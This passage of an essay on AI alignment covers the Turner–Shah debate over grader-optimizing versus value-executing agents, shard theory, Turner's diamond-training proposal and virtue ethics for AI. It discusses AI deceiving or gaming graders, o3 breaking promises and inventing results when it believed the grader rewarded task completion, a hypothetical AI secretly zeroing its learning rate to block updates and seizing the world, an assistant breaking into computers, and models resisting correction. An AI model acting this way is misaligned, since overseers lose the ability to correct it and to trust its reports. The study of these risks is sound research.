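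He is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These estimates are personal judgments, and they leave some room for the approach to work.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah thought Turner's argument was important but rejected its conclusion. He argued that any AI useful for hard problems will carry out plans that are extremely unusual among all possible plans, so something must be selecting them. In nearly every proposal he considers promising, people supply the information about which plans are good. If that information is slightly distorted, the AI's plans will be strongly selected for something slightly different from what people wanted. This leads to plans that fool the grader in designs that use one, and to agents that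 pursue a value nobody intended in designs that instill values directly.

Shah asked how the mother had produced a value-child, when she might just as easily have produced an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades keep falling. Trainers who want an AI to value diamonds could make similar mistakes and end up with an AI that values the wrong thing, even though it isn't trying to fool a grader. If they mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI, they may instill a value for pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with clear quartz.

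Turner complained that Shah demanded an explanation of how the values got into the agent but didn't ask how designers would produce an actor that wanted high scores. Separately, he denied that values have to be perfect. Another participant compared what the two designs require. To build an agent that wants high scores, designers must instill that motive and also find a grader that withstands every plan the agent can think of. To build a value-executor, an agent whose values steer its thinking but aren't quantities it tries to maximize, they need only instill the right motive. Teaching an AI what a diamond is shouldn't be much harder than teaching it what the grader is.

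Shah agreed that this gave some reason to prefer value-executors but doubted that the second requirement was an extra one. To instill the right value, trainers have to judge accurately what the AI is doing, or they will reward the wrong things. If they can do that, they already have a good grader. Shah admitted that this argument was loose, because the two designs might need different levels of accuracy. Perhaps solving 80% of the judging problem is enough to instill a value, while a grader that faces an actor requires solving more than 99% of it.

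The best reason for siding with Turner seems to be that judging an AI's behavior in training is easier than judging the plans of an agent whose goal is a high rating. Trainers have to judge only what the AI does during training, and an AI that doesn't want high ratings isn't trying to fool them. A grader that serves as an agent's goal has to judge whatever plans the agent devises for as long as it runs, including plans it devises after becoming much more capable. But this difference shrinks if ordinary training makes AI systems care about their graders. Turner wrote in 2022 that we probably wouldn't get agents that aim for high ratings. Later tests of OpenAI's o3, in which its behavior depended more and more on what it believed its grader rewarded, make that less certain. If a model starts to want high ratings partway through training, its trainers will face an agent that is looking for their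 mistakes, whichever design they intended.

Shah also argued that a value-executor could go wrong as it became smarter. Shah thinks that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through carelessness. A good grader, by contrast, could reject any plan that made the actor much smarter without improving the grader to match.

Turner's other complaint was that the parts of such a system work against each other, because the actor tries to fool the grader while the grader tries not to be fooled. Shah replied that an actor that wants only high scores has no conflict with itself. He said the conflict is between the AI and the people who built it, and that it also arises when a value-executor has slightly wrong values. Turner conceded that he had overstated the inner conflict, but said that an agent that wants high scores has a reason to manipulate its grader even when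 it has exactly the motive its designers intended. Shah answered that if everything went to plan, the grader would be good enough that nobody could manipulate it.

By the end, Shah and the other participant both thought the choice between the designs was not obvious. The other participant still preferred value-executors, and Shah, if forced to choose, leaned towards agents that seek high ratings. They also agreed that a way to read an AI's reasons from its internal workings would help most. Trainers could use it to see which values they were strengthening, and a grader could use it to detect a plan that the actor had designed to mislead the grader.

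Turner's argument establishes that, if the grader is flawed and the agent is capable, wanting high scores is worse than wanting what the scores are supposed to measure. But it doesn't show that designers can give an agent the better motive more easily than they can build a grader that is hard to fool.

### What supporters of approval can answer

How well a grader can judge a plan depends on what it can see. If it sees only a proposal to make a certain DNA sequence and release it into a pond, it has almost no way to tell whether the plan is safe. Shah notes that a good grader would also see the AI's reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the AI's whole training history. Deception is harder to hide from a grader that sees this reasoning, provided it is the AI's real reasoning.

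Approval also has an advantage when people don't yet know what they want. To instill a value for diamonds, trainers have to decide to reward diamonds rather than sapphires, but a judge who is unsure can give the highest rating to a plan that would help people decide. Shah preferred approval mainly for this reason, since the tasks people most want help with may include working out what they value.

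Wei Dai thought Turner's conclusions were stronger than his arguments justified. He compared graders to charitable funders, who read many proposals from people who want their money and respond by checking the proposals more carefully, not by giving up on grantmaking. Turner answered that funders have to deal with whatever applicants exist, whereas someone designing an AI from scratch can choose not to create an applicant who cares only about the funder's opinion. That answer works only if designers know how to create something better.

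Many supporters of approval don't intend to create such an applicant. Shah planned to use a robust grader to oversee training and accept whatever motives resulted, and Turner doesn't object in principle to using a grader for that. So they disagree partly about research priorities. Turner worried that people would waste years trying to build graders that no agent could exploit, while Shah thought the same work would help trainers notice when an AI had acquired a subtly wrong value.

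Supporters can also question whether value-executors avoid the problem. People don't search through every possible plan, yet they fall for scams and join cults, and some invent harmful ideologies without anyone deceiving them. Wei Dai argued that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to do as much thinking as that society does, and would come across dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner raised his estimate of how common such ideas are, but noted that in most of these cases other people are trying to deceive the victim.

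Turner himself says, though, that the deception can come from inside the agent. In his example, a shard for luxury goods proposes buying a golden laptop and emphasizes that the purchase would stimulate the economy, to win the support of the shard for helping others. In people, this is called motivated reasoning. Turner expects it to stop once an agent is smart enough for its shards to agree on a common set of values, but until then its shards play the roles of actor and grader on a small scale.

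## Whether an agent can safely act on imperfect values

An agent that wants high scores is safe only if its grader has no mistakes worth exploiting. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), Turner argues that a value-executor can be safe even if its values have such mistakes, because it uses those values to guide its search for plans and doesn't look for the plans that activate them most strongly.

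Turner first describes two students who both care about school. One cares slightly more about grades and practices test-taking tricks, while the other cares slightly more about learning and occasionally forgets a quiz while reading about physics. Their values differ, but both will probably learn a lot and get good grades.

### What a liking for candy is made of

Turner supposes that a liking for candy consists of a few thousand small rules, which tens of thousands of rewards have built up over a lifetime. For example:

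- If there is candy in the middle of the visual field, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a goal.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

A person who lost the salivation rule would still like candy. So would a person who responded to the word "sweets" instead, or whose rules became somewhat stronger or weaker. The concept of candy matters more than any one rule. If flowers replaced candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry.

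A value also doesn't have to work in every situation. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive towards his wife whenever they stay at one vacation home. If he knows this about himself, he can avoid the house and try to change, though he may learn it only by hurting her. But Charles Foster, who commented on a draft, noted that a value trainers instill in one setting may be inactive in another where they need it.

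Small changes to an agent's values can also do harm. One reader worried that slightly strengthening the candy value might suddenly make killing everyone and taking their candy the most attractive plan. Turner agreed that some small changes would have sudden, large effects, called this a key source of danger, and said he wanted to learn which changes those are. The assistant with the unfinished analysis is an example of how this could happen. If honesty has 90% of the weight and task completion has 10%, admitting the truth scores 0.92 and breaking into other computers scores 0.90. If honesty loses enough of its rules to fall to 85%, admitting the truth scores only 0.88, and the assistant breaks in. If the original scores were far enough apart, the same loss would not change the assistant's choice.

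Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a grader can also keep working when damaged. If it compared each plan with a billion patterns and averaged the results, it would work about as well with a few patterns missing. Having many parts protects a value or a grader against random losses, but not against a search for an input that fools it. The candy example therefore can't show that values are safer than graders, because that depends on whether anything is searching for such inputs.

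### Why Turner calls maximizing a value a type error

Turner says that maximizing a value is a type error, the programming term for an operation that makes no sense for the kind of data it is applied to, such as taking the square root of a person's name. He defines a value as something that makes some actions more likely and others less likely, depending on what the agent is thinking about. A rule for grabbing visible candy doesn't rank possible futures, so there is nothing in it to maximize. One could look for whatever made the candy neurons fire fastest, but that would probably be some bizarre stimulus rather than a future full of candy.

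Turner admits that this is pedantic in one sense, because people who talk about maximizing their values usually just mean doing as well as possible by their own standards. He is criticizing the common warning that a slightly wrong goal becomes disastrous when a powerful agent optimizes it. That warning rests on the assumption that the agent has a quantity to maximize.

One commenter answered that people can turn a value into a quantity to maximize. Suppose the value-child moves to a tropical island during a pandemic to live with an indulgent grandmother. He loses the classrooms and classmates that his habits depended on, and is now distracted by cakes and the ocean. He could notice that he has always tended to work hard, adopt hard work as an explicit goal, and plan around the distractions. Another reader replied that his existing values would have to favor adopting this goal, and that his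 idea of hard work would be no easier to maximize than the shard it came from. The first point seems right. The second seems wrong, because a boy who decides to study for as many hours as possible has given himself a number to maximize. Turner's claim describes how values start out, so an agent could still construct such a quantity later. It has most reason to do so in unfamiliar situations, where its old habits are least useful.

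### Why an agent might avoid fooling itself

Turner's main argument is that an agent able to think about its own thinking will avoid inputs that would fool its values. He uses an agent that wants diamonds:

1. The agent chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
2. It can predict where a line of thought would lead. For example, it could work on better ways to make diamonds, or it could explore plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, which might trick it into approving them.
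3. It predicts that simulating them would lead to few diamonds.
4. It therefore works on its methods, and avoids the worst of the optimizer's curse.

The argument treats choosing what to think about as a decision like any other. For example, a writer decides whether to spend five more minutes on a paragraph. The argument also assumes that the agent judges plans by its present values. Someone who wants to see their friends could look for the thought that would most strongly convince them they were with friends, but they can foresee that this would leave them daydreaming alone, which isn't what they want.

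Vivek Hebbar, who discussed these ideas with Turner, suggested that an agent has an ideal goal that its evaluator only estimates, so the evaluator would give a low rating to a plan to search very widely. Turner liked this suggestion but doubted that people have an ideal goal underneath their shards.

The step about prediction is the hardest to establish. An agent can't recognize the plan that will fool it, since then the plan wouldn't fool it. It has to know which kinds of thinking tend to mislead it, much as people learn not to make big decisions late at night. Wanting diamonds gives it a reason to learn this, but not the knowledge itself. Turner speculates that realistic training will provide that knowledge, because an agent whose choices affect what it sees next has to learn to predict itself.

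### The planning loop, step by step

In an appendix, Turner sketches in rough code how such an agent might plan. The code does the following:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing.
2. Have the world model predict what would happen, and have the diamond shard score the prediction.
3. Have the world model suggest five changes to the plan.
4. For each change, predict and score the result. If the score beats the current plan's, adopt the changed plan and record its score.
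5. Carry out the plan. If that completes the task, stop. Otherwise, go back for five more suggestions.

According to a comment in the code, the agent should keep changing the plan until it can't improve it further, but the code as written makes it act after every five suggestions. Turner warns that the sketch leaves out a lot. "Carrying out the plan" can include thinking, such as starting a different kind of search, so the agent can predict what a search would lead to before beginning it. The four-step argument would apply here.

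The code surprised Shah because it looked to him like the design Turner had rejected, in which one part suggests and selects changes and another part scores them. Turner replied that instead of a diamond shard, a grader-optimizer would have a shard for making its diamond-scorer give high scores.

Shah then compared the two versions. Turner's agent evaluates a plan by how many diamonds it will produce, while the agent in the rejected design evaluates it by how highly the scorer would rate it. The loop is otherwise identical, and a careful scorer could give low ratings to plans that would trick it. Shah concluded that the choice depends on whether the scorer is easier to fool than the world model, and Turner hadn't shown that it is.

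Turner answered that the suggestions would differ as well. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman not only judge plans differently but also think of different plans, because they have spent years caring about different things. An agent rewarded in training for high ratings would have learned tricks for getting them, and might suggest studying the scorer's code. An agent that had learned to pursue diamonds would have had no practice at such tricks. Shah accepted that the histories would matter, but said Turner then had to explain how training would produce the better history. Turner conceded that he still had no satisfactory definition of a grader-optimizer.

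The code plainly contains a grader, in the broad sense of anything that scores a plan, and making small changes to the plan does not keep the grader's errors small. Suppose each suggestion changes the plan's true value and the error in its score by independent random amounts, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The agent keeps only the changes that raise the score. Each of these raises it by about 1.13 on average, and half of that is error. After a hundred such changes, the plan looks about 113 points better but is only about 56 points better. The agent has still gained, but the overrating grows, on average, with every change it keeps. If the loop is safer than an exhaustive search, that must be because of the quality of the suggestions and the agent's ability to foresee which searches would mislead it.

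### Training an AI to want diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* is Turner's proposal for producing such an agent. In its story, an AI ends up taking over the world to make diamonds. Turner chose diamonds to set aside the difficulty of specifying human values, and his proposal uses only ordinary training methods.

In Turner's hypothetical training process, a large network first learns to predict images, text and other data, which gives it a concept of diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, trainers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the robot when it approaches a diamond and penalizing it when it approaches something else put in the diamond's place, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 of these trials. The robot doesn't yet understand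 that it is in training, so it can't pretend, and any difference in how it treats diamonds and sapphires reflects a difference in how they now affect its decisions.

The tasks then become harder, from walking across a room to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. They require different skills, but each ends with the robot near a diamond and receiving a reward, so Turner expects the diamond shard to grow more than any other. Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to protect that shard. It could test each update on a copy of itself, return to an earlier version if its values had shifted, or block an update by secretly setting its learning rate to zero.

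Turner argues more generally in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that grading no agent can exploit is unnecessary, extremely hard to achieve and unnatural. The trainers in the diamond story don't need such grading because they judge only what the robot actually does.

Those judgments still have to be good. Turner expected a few accidental rewards to do little harm. One critic replied that the dangerous mistakes are consistent ones, such as rewarding the robot whenever it approaches a convincing fake. The critic argued that "diamonds, or fakes good enough to fool most people" would fit those rewards better than "diamonds", and that it is also a natural concept because people use both in the same kinds of jewelry. Turner answered that many later rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games, would do little to strengthen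 a preference for things that look like diamonds. Still, he became slightly more worried and accepted that trainers might need considerable skill in choosing rewards. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares argued that the agent might acquire subgoals about glitter or nearness to diamonds. Turner agreed that a badly formed diamond shard was a primary way his account could fail.

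Turner expected the AI to value reward only weakly, because he thought it would learn about its training after it had come to care about diamonds. The tests of o3 make that less certain, and an AI that cared mainly about its grader wouldn't have the motive the four-step argument requires.

### Wide searches and mistaken values

Even an AI with the right motive can make mistakes. Turner accepts that some inputs can fool a diamond shard, and claims only that the shard won't favor a plan to fool itself. He expects the resulting errors to be modest, like a person passing over a good research project because they were grumpy when they considered it. That is plausible for someone choosing among three projects, but less reassuring for an AI that designs new technology, because a single overrated plan could do great damage.

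Hard problems may also require the AI to consider many more plans. Turner raises this objection in an imagined conversation with Soares, who asks whether getting smarter is much the same as considering more options. Turner replies that an AI that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that leaves it deluded, so it will avoid searches that it expects to delude it.

A defender of shard theory compared acting on imperfect values to choosing pictures with an unreliable face detector. Suppose a program generates 10,000 realistic images and the detector picks the five that look most like faces. They will almost certainly be faces, because the program rarely produces anything strange enough to fool the detector. A search through every possible arrangement of pixels would find meaningless patterns with higher scores. A critic agreed about the faces but noted that 10,000 images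 is a small search. If a problem is hard enough, its solution may be as far from the AI's usual ideas as the plans that would fool it, so the AI would risk finding such a plan while looking for the solution. Nobody in the exchange showed how often that would happen.

An AI can also go wrong while judging correctly by its own standards. Suppose trainers reward an AI for earning money, and counterfeit money never comes up in training. The AI might come to value printed banknotes as much as earned ones. If it then counterfeits money, it isn't fooling itself, because it gets what it values. The defender replied that training would have taught the AI to think of plans like getting a job, and would never have rewarded it for thinking about counterfeiting. But an AI clever enough to think of opening a print shop could also think of printing money.

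Byrnes made the same point about diamonds. If the AI's concept of a diamond differs from its designer's, the AI may believe it has found a brilliant new way to make diamonds, while the designer sees it exploiting a loophole. In response to a similar objection, Turner said that a difference in values isn't always harmful. For example, a child who likes mocha isn't trying to thwart a parent who likes lattes. He agreed that it would be a disaster if an AI wanted paperclips and people wanted love, but he attributed that to the AI's reasons for seizing power, not to the optimizer's curse. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't help the designer avoid the disaster.

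So the four-step argument protects whatever the agent values, including values that its designers never intended. Vague values are another difficulty. One reader asked what an AI that valued humans would do about uploading minds to computers, and whether it might keep everyone alive in a coma. Turner's own list of open problems includes a milder case, in which an AI that believed it was a robot discovers that it is software running across a server farm. It is unclear what being near a diamond would then mean to it.

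In other cases, the value is sound but doesn't become active in time. Someone who hates spiders might bet that they can sleep in a haunted house. If they don't picture the night in detail, they may not think of spiders until they wake with one on their nose. An explicit rule to check every plan for spiders would have prevented this. An AI could use such rules too, but only for dangers it already knew to check for.

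### When someone else is looking for the mistake

Turner's argument is about what an agent looks for itself, so it gives little reason to think the agent could resist someone trying to mislead it. He concedes that if something bent on minimizing hard work controlled everything the value-child saw, he would expect it to find inputs that fooled the child.

Part of Turner's argument still holds in such cases. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, considers AI systems that rely on a helper, such as a model that supplies their training signal. The main system is more likely to exploit its helper if it has an incentive to do so and if it is capable enough to work out how. Removing the incentive, as Turner proposes, should therefore remove one source of attacks. But the agent's good motives do not reduce the incentive a fraudster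 or a rival AI has to attack.

An agent also can't protect itself from hostile people just by choosing its thoughts carefully, because other people choose some of what it reads and sees. It could treat suspicious messages warily or ask for a second opinion, and an agent that cared about diamonds would want to. But networks that perform well under normal conditions can fail on inputs designed by an attacker, and training them against a wider variety of attackers has made new attacks slower to find but has not ruled them out. A value-executor that deals with strangers therefore needs some of the resistance to deception that Turner hoped to do without, at least for the inputs that strangers can give it.

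## Whether situation-bound values amount to virtues

People who deal with strangers also have to resist manipulation, and we usually say that those who succeed have good character. An honest accountant stays honest when a client offers clever reasons for changing the books. If contextual values could develop into dispositions like that, shard theory would support the hope that capable AI can behave well without maximizing anything.

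### Habit, judgement and totals

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people don't get moral virtues from nature. A stone will never learn to rise, even if someone throws it upward ten thousand times, but people can form habits. They become builders by building, and they become just by doing just acts. Practice also produces bad builders and cowards, so Aristotle thinks it matters enormously which habits people form when young. He wants children to learn to enjoy the right things and feel pain at the wrong ones.

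This is close to the story of the baby and the juice pouch, in which early rewards affect what the baby tries next. (A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* saw the same idea of habit in a formal rule by Peli Grietzer, one of the maze researchers.) But Aristotle thinks intellectual virtues, including practical wisdom, need time and experience and come mostly from teaching, which Pope and Turner leave out of their account.

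Virtues also resemble shards in that they depend on the situation. Aristotle denies that precise rules can settle particular cases, and says that people have to judge what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds is too little, it doesn't follow that the trainer should order six, which might be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. But virtuous behavior changes only with differences that matter. The wrestler's size is a good reason to serve more food, whereas the assistant that told the truth in conversation and invented results in a coding environment had no good reason to act differently in the two settings.

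An honest person doesn't add up the benefits of a lie before rejecting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a person treats the fact that something would be a lie as a strong reason not to say it, though other reasons can sometimes override it. Virtuous people do consider consequences, because it would be reckless not to, but they don't convert honesty, kindness and everything else into one quantity and maximize it. In this respect a value-executor is more like a virtuous person than an outcome maximizer is.

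Adding up bids is still a kind of calculation, though. The assistant tells the truth in conversation only because honesty outweighs completion there, so inventing the results has some appeal for it even then. Virtue ethicists distinguish full virtue from continence, which is doing the right thing after struggling against a desire to do otherwise. By that standard, the assistant is only continent. A practically wise person may see honesty as the only thing that matters in a given case, while a well-meaning teenager still weighs it against the bad personal consequences. A shard could have an effect similar to practical wisdom if it stopped the agent from developing the idea of lying.

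### Reasons and practical wisdom

Aristotle says that a person can do a just act without acting justly, just as someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck or because another person dictated it. To act justly, the person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. So someone who deals honestly only for fear of discovery doesn't have the virtue of honesty.

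In the promise test, OpenAI's o3 behaved in a way that meets none of the harder conditions. Its late snapshot usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but usually broke it when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Anyone who saw only the first result would think the model trustworthy.

An honesty shard could be about telling the truth, just as the juice shard is about juice. But rewarding an honest answer also strengthens any other thoughts that led to it, such as a guess about what the user wants to hear or a worry that someone might check. Trainers who look only at the answers can't tell which of these they are strengthening.

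Even an agent that aims at virtue can act for the wrong reason. The philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a man who visits a friend in hospital and tells her he came because the visit would maximize general happiness. She would probably find this less comforting than if he had wanted to see her. The philosopher Simon Keller adds that she would be no happier to hear that he came because a virtuous person would. An AI trained to do whatever a virtuous agent would do might similarly end up caring about whether its actions fit that description, and not about the person it is helping. Turner makes a similar complaint about the schoolboy who aims for a high rating from his mother instead of trying to learn.

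A virtue also affects much more than a person's actions. Honest people prefer honest friends, raise their children to be honest, and feel shocked when someone close to them cheats. According to the encyclopedia, it is therefore reckless to credit someone with a virtue after seeing one good act, or even a series of similar acts, without knowing their reasons. Turner's liking for candy has some of this variety, with its thousands of small rules for noticing, planning and salivating. An honesty shard could have it too if training rewarded honesty in enough different ways.

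Aristotle uses the term "natural virtue" for good impulses without practical wisdom. Kind children have it, but they often hurt the people they mean to help because they don't know what will help. Adults with practical wisdom won't hide a painful truth from someone who needs to know it. Without this wisdom, some apparently good traits can make a person more dangerous, as courage does in a criminal.

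A single shard is more like natural virtue. A strong kindness shard might favor a comforting lie even when the listener needed to know the truth. The agent's world model could supply part of the missing practical wisdom, because a capable AI can predict the effects of the lie much better than a child can. But practical wisdom also includes recognizing which considerations matter most in a particular case. In a shard-based agent, this would depend on how the shards' bids combine, and shard theory has no settled account of that.

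### What the obedience experiments showed

Virtues that hold up across very different situations are the hardest to get from contextual values. Much of the evidence about people comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose volunteers believed they were helping with a study of learning. Each volunteer read questions to a man strapped into a chair and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. He refused to go on at 150 volts, screamed at 270, and stopped responding after 330. If the volunteer objected, the experimenter replied politely that the experiment required them to continue. In the standard version, 65% of volunteers went all the way to 450 volts.

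Other experiments found that small changes in circumstances could greatly affect whether people helped. In one, volunteers heard a crash in the next room and a woman crying that she couldn't free her foot. In another, seminary students passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk.

| Experiment | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shocks | The experimenter gives the orders | 65% continue to 450 volts |
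| | Someone posing as another volunteer takes over | 20% continue to 450 volts |
| Woman in the next room | Volunteer is alone | 70% offer help |
| | Volunteer is with a stranger who does nothing | 7% offer help |
| Man in the doorway | Student is early | 63% stop |
| | Student is on time | 45% stop |
| | Student is late | 10% stop |

It made no difference whether the seminary students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan.

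Pope and Turner cite Milgram's obedience experiments as an example of the behavior that contextual values would produce. A person's strong values against hurting people may be active at home and with friends, but an experimenter's instructions activate other values. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman argue from such experiments that most people lack the virtues Aristotle described, because a compassionate person would respond to the screams and would help even if a stranger nearby did nothing or time was short. Milgram's work is Harman's main evidence, according to *The indispensability of character* (2001). Harman says that people who explain behavior by character overlook the power of circumstances, and *A Response to Harman* notes that he regards virtue ethics as the main moral theory with this flaw.

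Doris accepts that someone may act the same way whenever a particular situation comes up, and calls such a disposition a local trait. In a study of more than 8,000 schoolchildren, those who cheated in one exam were likely to cheat in the next, but the researchers could infer almost nothing from this about whether they would steal unattended money or fake an athletic record. One person can therefore have both local honesty and local dishonesty.

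That is awkward for anyone who hopes that shards will turn into virtues, because shard theory predicts local traits. If these experiments support the theory, they also suggest that an agent built from contextual values will be honest in some situations and dishonest in others. The agent might never notice the inconsistency, since each value would be inactive while the other was active.

People are also bad at predicting how strongly circumstances will affect them. Milgram asked another group to imagine taking part, and on average they thought they would stop at around 150 volts. Nobody expected to go beyond 300, and they thought at most 1 or 2% of other people would reach 450. Doris argues that this confidence in character puts people at risk. He imagines a married person whose spouse is away and who is invited to dinner by a colleague they have long flirted with. They might go because they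 trust themselves to be faithful, but Doris advises them to stay at home, much as the shopper avoids the sweets aisle.

### How virtue ethicists reply

The most common reply is that virtue is rare. Plato and Aristotle thought so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) points out that Doris accepts that a few people may be virtuous. He answers that virtue ethics loses much of its appeal if hardly anyone can become the kind of person it recommends. Rarity would matter less for AI in one way, because developers would need to produce a virtuous model only once and could then copy it. But shard theory is supposed to describe how people acquire their values, and if most people don't become virtuous, we shouldn't expect AI to become virtuous just because its training uses rewards.

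In *Virtue, character and situation*, Webber (2006) argues that experiments such as Milgram's don't show that people lack general traits. He defines a trait as a disposition to feel inclined, with a certain strength, to respond to a certain kind of thing. Someone can have a trait and not act on it because another inclination is stronger. Many of Milgram's volunteers showed signs of severe strain, which suggests that they felt compassion but deferred to the experimenter anyway. When two experimenters disagreed at 150 volts about whether to go on, all the volunteers stopped.

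Webber's inclinations closely resemble shards that bid, so his account suggests two ways contextual values could produce Milgram's results. People might have many narrow forms of compassion, none of which is active in a laboratory, or they might have one broad form that is active there but is outweighed by deference. Only the first would rule out general compassion. The second would still worry a designer, because a volunteer whose compassion is outweighed still gives the shocks. The second case also resembles the o3 transcript in which the model recalled that breaking a commitment was a serious failure and then broke its promise.

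The seminary experiment is harder to explain as a contest between inclinations. Some of the hurried students apparently didn't notice that the man needed help, so they may have had no compassionate inclination for their hurry to outweigh. Doris uses this against philosophers who define virtue as reliably seeing what matters, with less emphasis on behavior. In the bidding formula, it would mean that the situation had made the compassion value itself less active.

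Critics have also questioned whether the experiments are good evidence about character. In one of the best known, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a payphone helped a woman pick up some papers, while only 1 of 25 who had found nothing did so. Later attempts to repeat it gave very different results, and Webber adds that picking up papers is too trivial a test of compassion. People may also behave better in public than in laboratories. A study of 219 camera recordings of aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of cases. On average, though, fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present stepped in.

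Rachana Kamtekar, a philosopher of ancient ethics, replies that Doris and Harman expect the wrong sort of consistency. A person's behavior may look erratic to others but make sense given their own values and plans. That could be true of many people, but it wouldn't help someone who has to predict what an AI will do.

The philosopher Peter Goldie makes a suggestion that is more useful for AI. He accepts that people's traits are mostly local but thinks people can broaden them. In Webber's example, someone who likes being sociable but is sociable only in certain settings can keep seeking out situations that bring it out until the habit spreads. Trainers could do something similar by rewarding honesty in many settings. The reach-or-wait example shows how this might work. Suppose the network has a feature for "this would be a lie" that is active in law, coding and casual conversation. Rewarding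 honesty in any of these areas would then make the feature more influential in all of them, just as a prediction of reward could gain influence across many tasks.

A value that activates whenever the agent could lie is still contextual, but the virtue of honesty doesn't need to be broader than that. A value can therefore depend on context and still be a virtue. Whether it is one depends on which features activate it and whether it is strong enough to outweigh the agent's other values. If the network represents a false medical claim and a faked test result in unrelated ways, trainers may get two local traits, however many examples they use.

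### The case for aiming at virtues

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks developers should aim for virtues. His essay *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) compares this with three other targets. An AI that pursues good consequences has a reason to gain power, which brings it into conflict with people who have different values or don't trust it. An AI that follows fixed rules is safer, but the rules will be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. An obedient AI will do terrible things for a bad user, so people will fight over who controls it. Ngo would rather have politicians with integrity, honor, kindness and a sense of duty than politicians who resemble any of these three AIs.

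He expects virtues to guide an AI in cases that its rules don't cover. A person who follows a rule against lying may still mislead people with true statements, whereas an honest person tries to make sure others understand. Virtues also let an AI use what it knows about its situation. An instruction that is harmless for one AI to follow may be dangerous if a million follow it, and an instruction from a president may call for more or less caution than one from an ordinary user.

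Ngo also thinks virtuous AIs could cooperate more easily, because honesty lets a group of agents trust one another and gives each a reason to stay honest. And people who disagree about whether a politician has done good often agree about which virtues the politician has.

Ngo's most ambitious claim is that virtuous AI would be hard to corrupt. People who judge lies by their results can talk themselves into a white lie more easily than people who are strongly committed to honesty. Ngo therefore expects virtuous models to keep their values when people try to retrain them to do harm, which might make it safe to release models that users can modify. This argument assumes a reliability of character that Doris thinks most people lack. Evidence from current models also gives reason for doubt, since training GPT-4o on flawed code made it malicious on unrelated subjects. A model that could resist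 bad retraining might also resist its developers' attempts to correct a mistake in its values.

Ngo admits that virtues give an AI more freedom in making decisions, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. He thinks this will be true of advanced AI in any case. A reader pointed out that developers would still need to test models with staged temptations, which a model aware of its situation might recognize. Ngo agreed that his proposal doesn't solve this problem.

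### Objections from consequentialists

One committed consequentialist replied that caring about anything means caring about what happens to it. He gave the example of an air safety agency, which people want to prevent crashes, and said that an admirable leader who doesn't think hard about consequences would be a poor choice to run it. Another reader answered that a superintelligent AI with the sole objective of preventing crashes would destroy every plane and everyone able to build one. Both examples are caricatures, because virtue ethicists expect a good person in that job to study the causes of crashes, and sophisticated consequentialists care about more than one statistic. Ngo himself answered that someone who loves another person will naturally try to bring about good outcomes for them. A virtuous AI could therefore pursue results without ranking every possible state of the world.

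The consequentialist also expected an AI that played fair to lose to one that would do anything to win. Ngo's point about trust is a partial answer, since honest agents can make agreements that ruthless ones can't. But this advantage depends on honest agents being able to recognize one another, and a dishonest AI has an incentive to imitate an honest one. A reader who agreed with Ngo thought this made it more important to be able to verify a model's honesty from its weights.

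Several readers doubted that people agree about virtues as much as they seem to. Almost everyone approves of kindness and duty, but they disagree about who deserves the kindness and what the duty is to, and people have killed for honor. An agent can also exploit this vagueness by deciding that its opponent broke a promise and that attacking is therefore just. This resembles the motivated reasoning that Turner expects when one shard needs support from others. The encyclopedia's entry on virtue ethics offers a partial defense, which is that words such as "callous", "grasping" and "disloyal" rule out many actions specifically, and that people also need judgement to apply rules. That defense makes virtues about as usable as rules, but doesn't show that an AI would interpret them as people do.

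Another objection is that the proposal doesn't avoid the hard part of alignment. If developers could reliably give an AI the virtues they intended, they could probably give it a direct concern for humanity instead. Virtues can also go wrong when taken too far. Courage can turn into recklessness, and self-discipline into asceticism. A defender replied that people know roughly how to bring up a virtuous child, or even train a well-behaved dog, but have little idea how to bring up a good consequentialist. That is a reasonable argument for trying virtues first. However, the critic doubted that AI has the inborn tendencies that make a child's upbringing work, which recalls Geoffrey Miller's point that genes may supply more of our values than Pope and Turner allow.

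### Stated aims and trained dispositions

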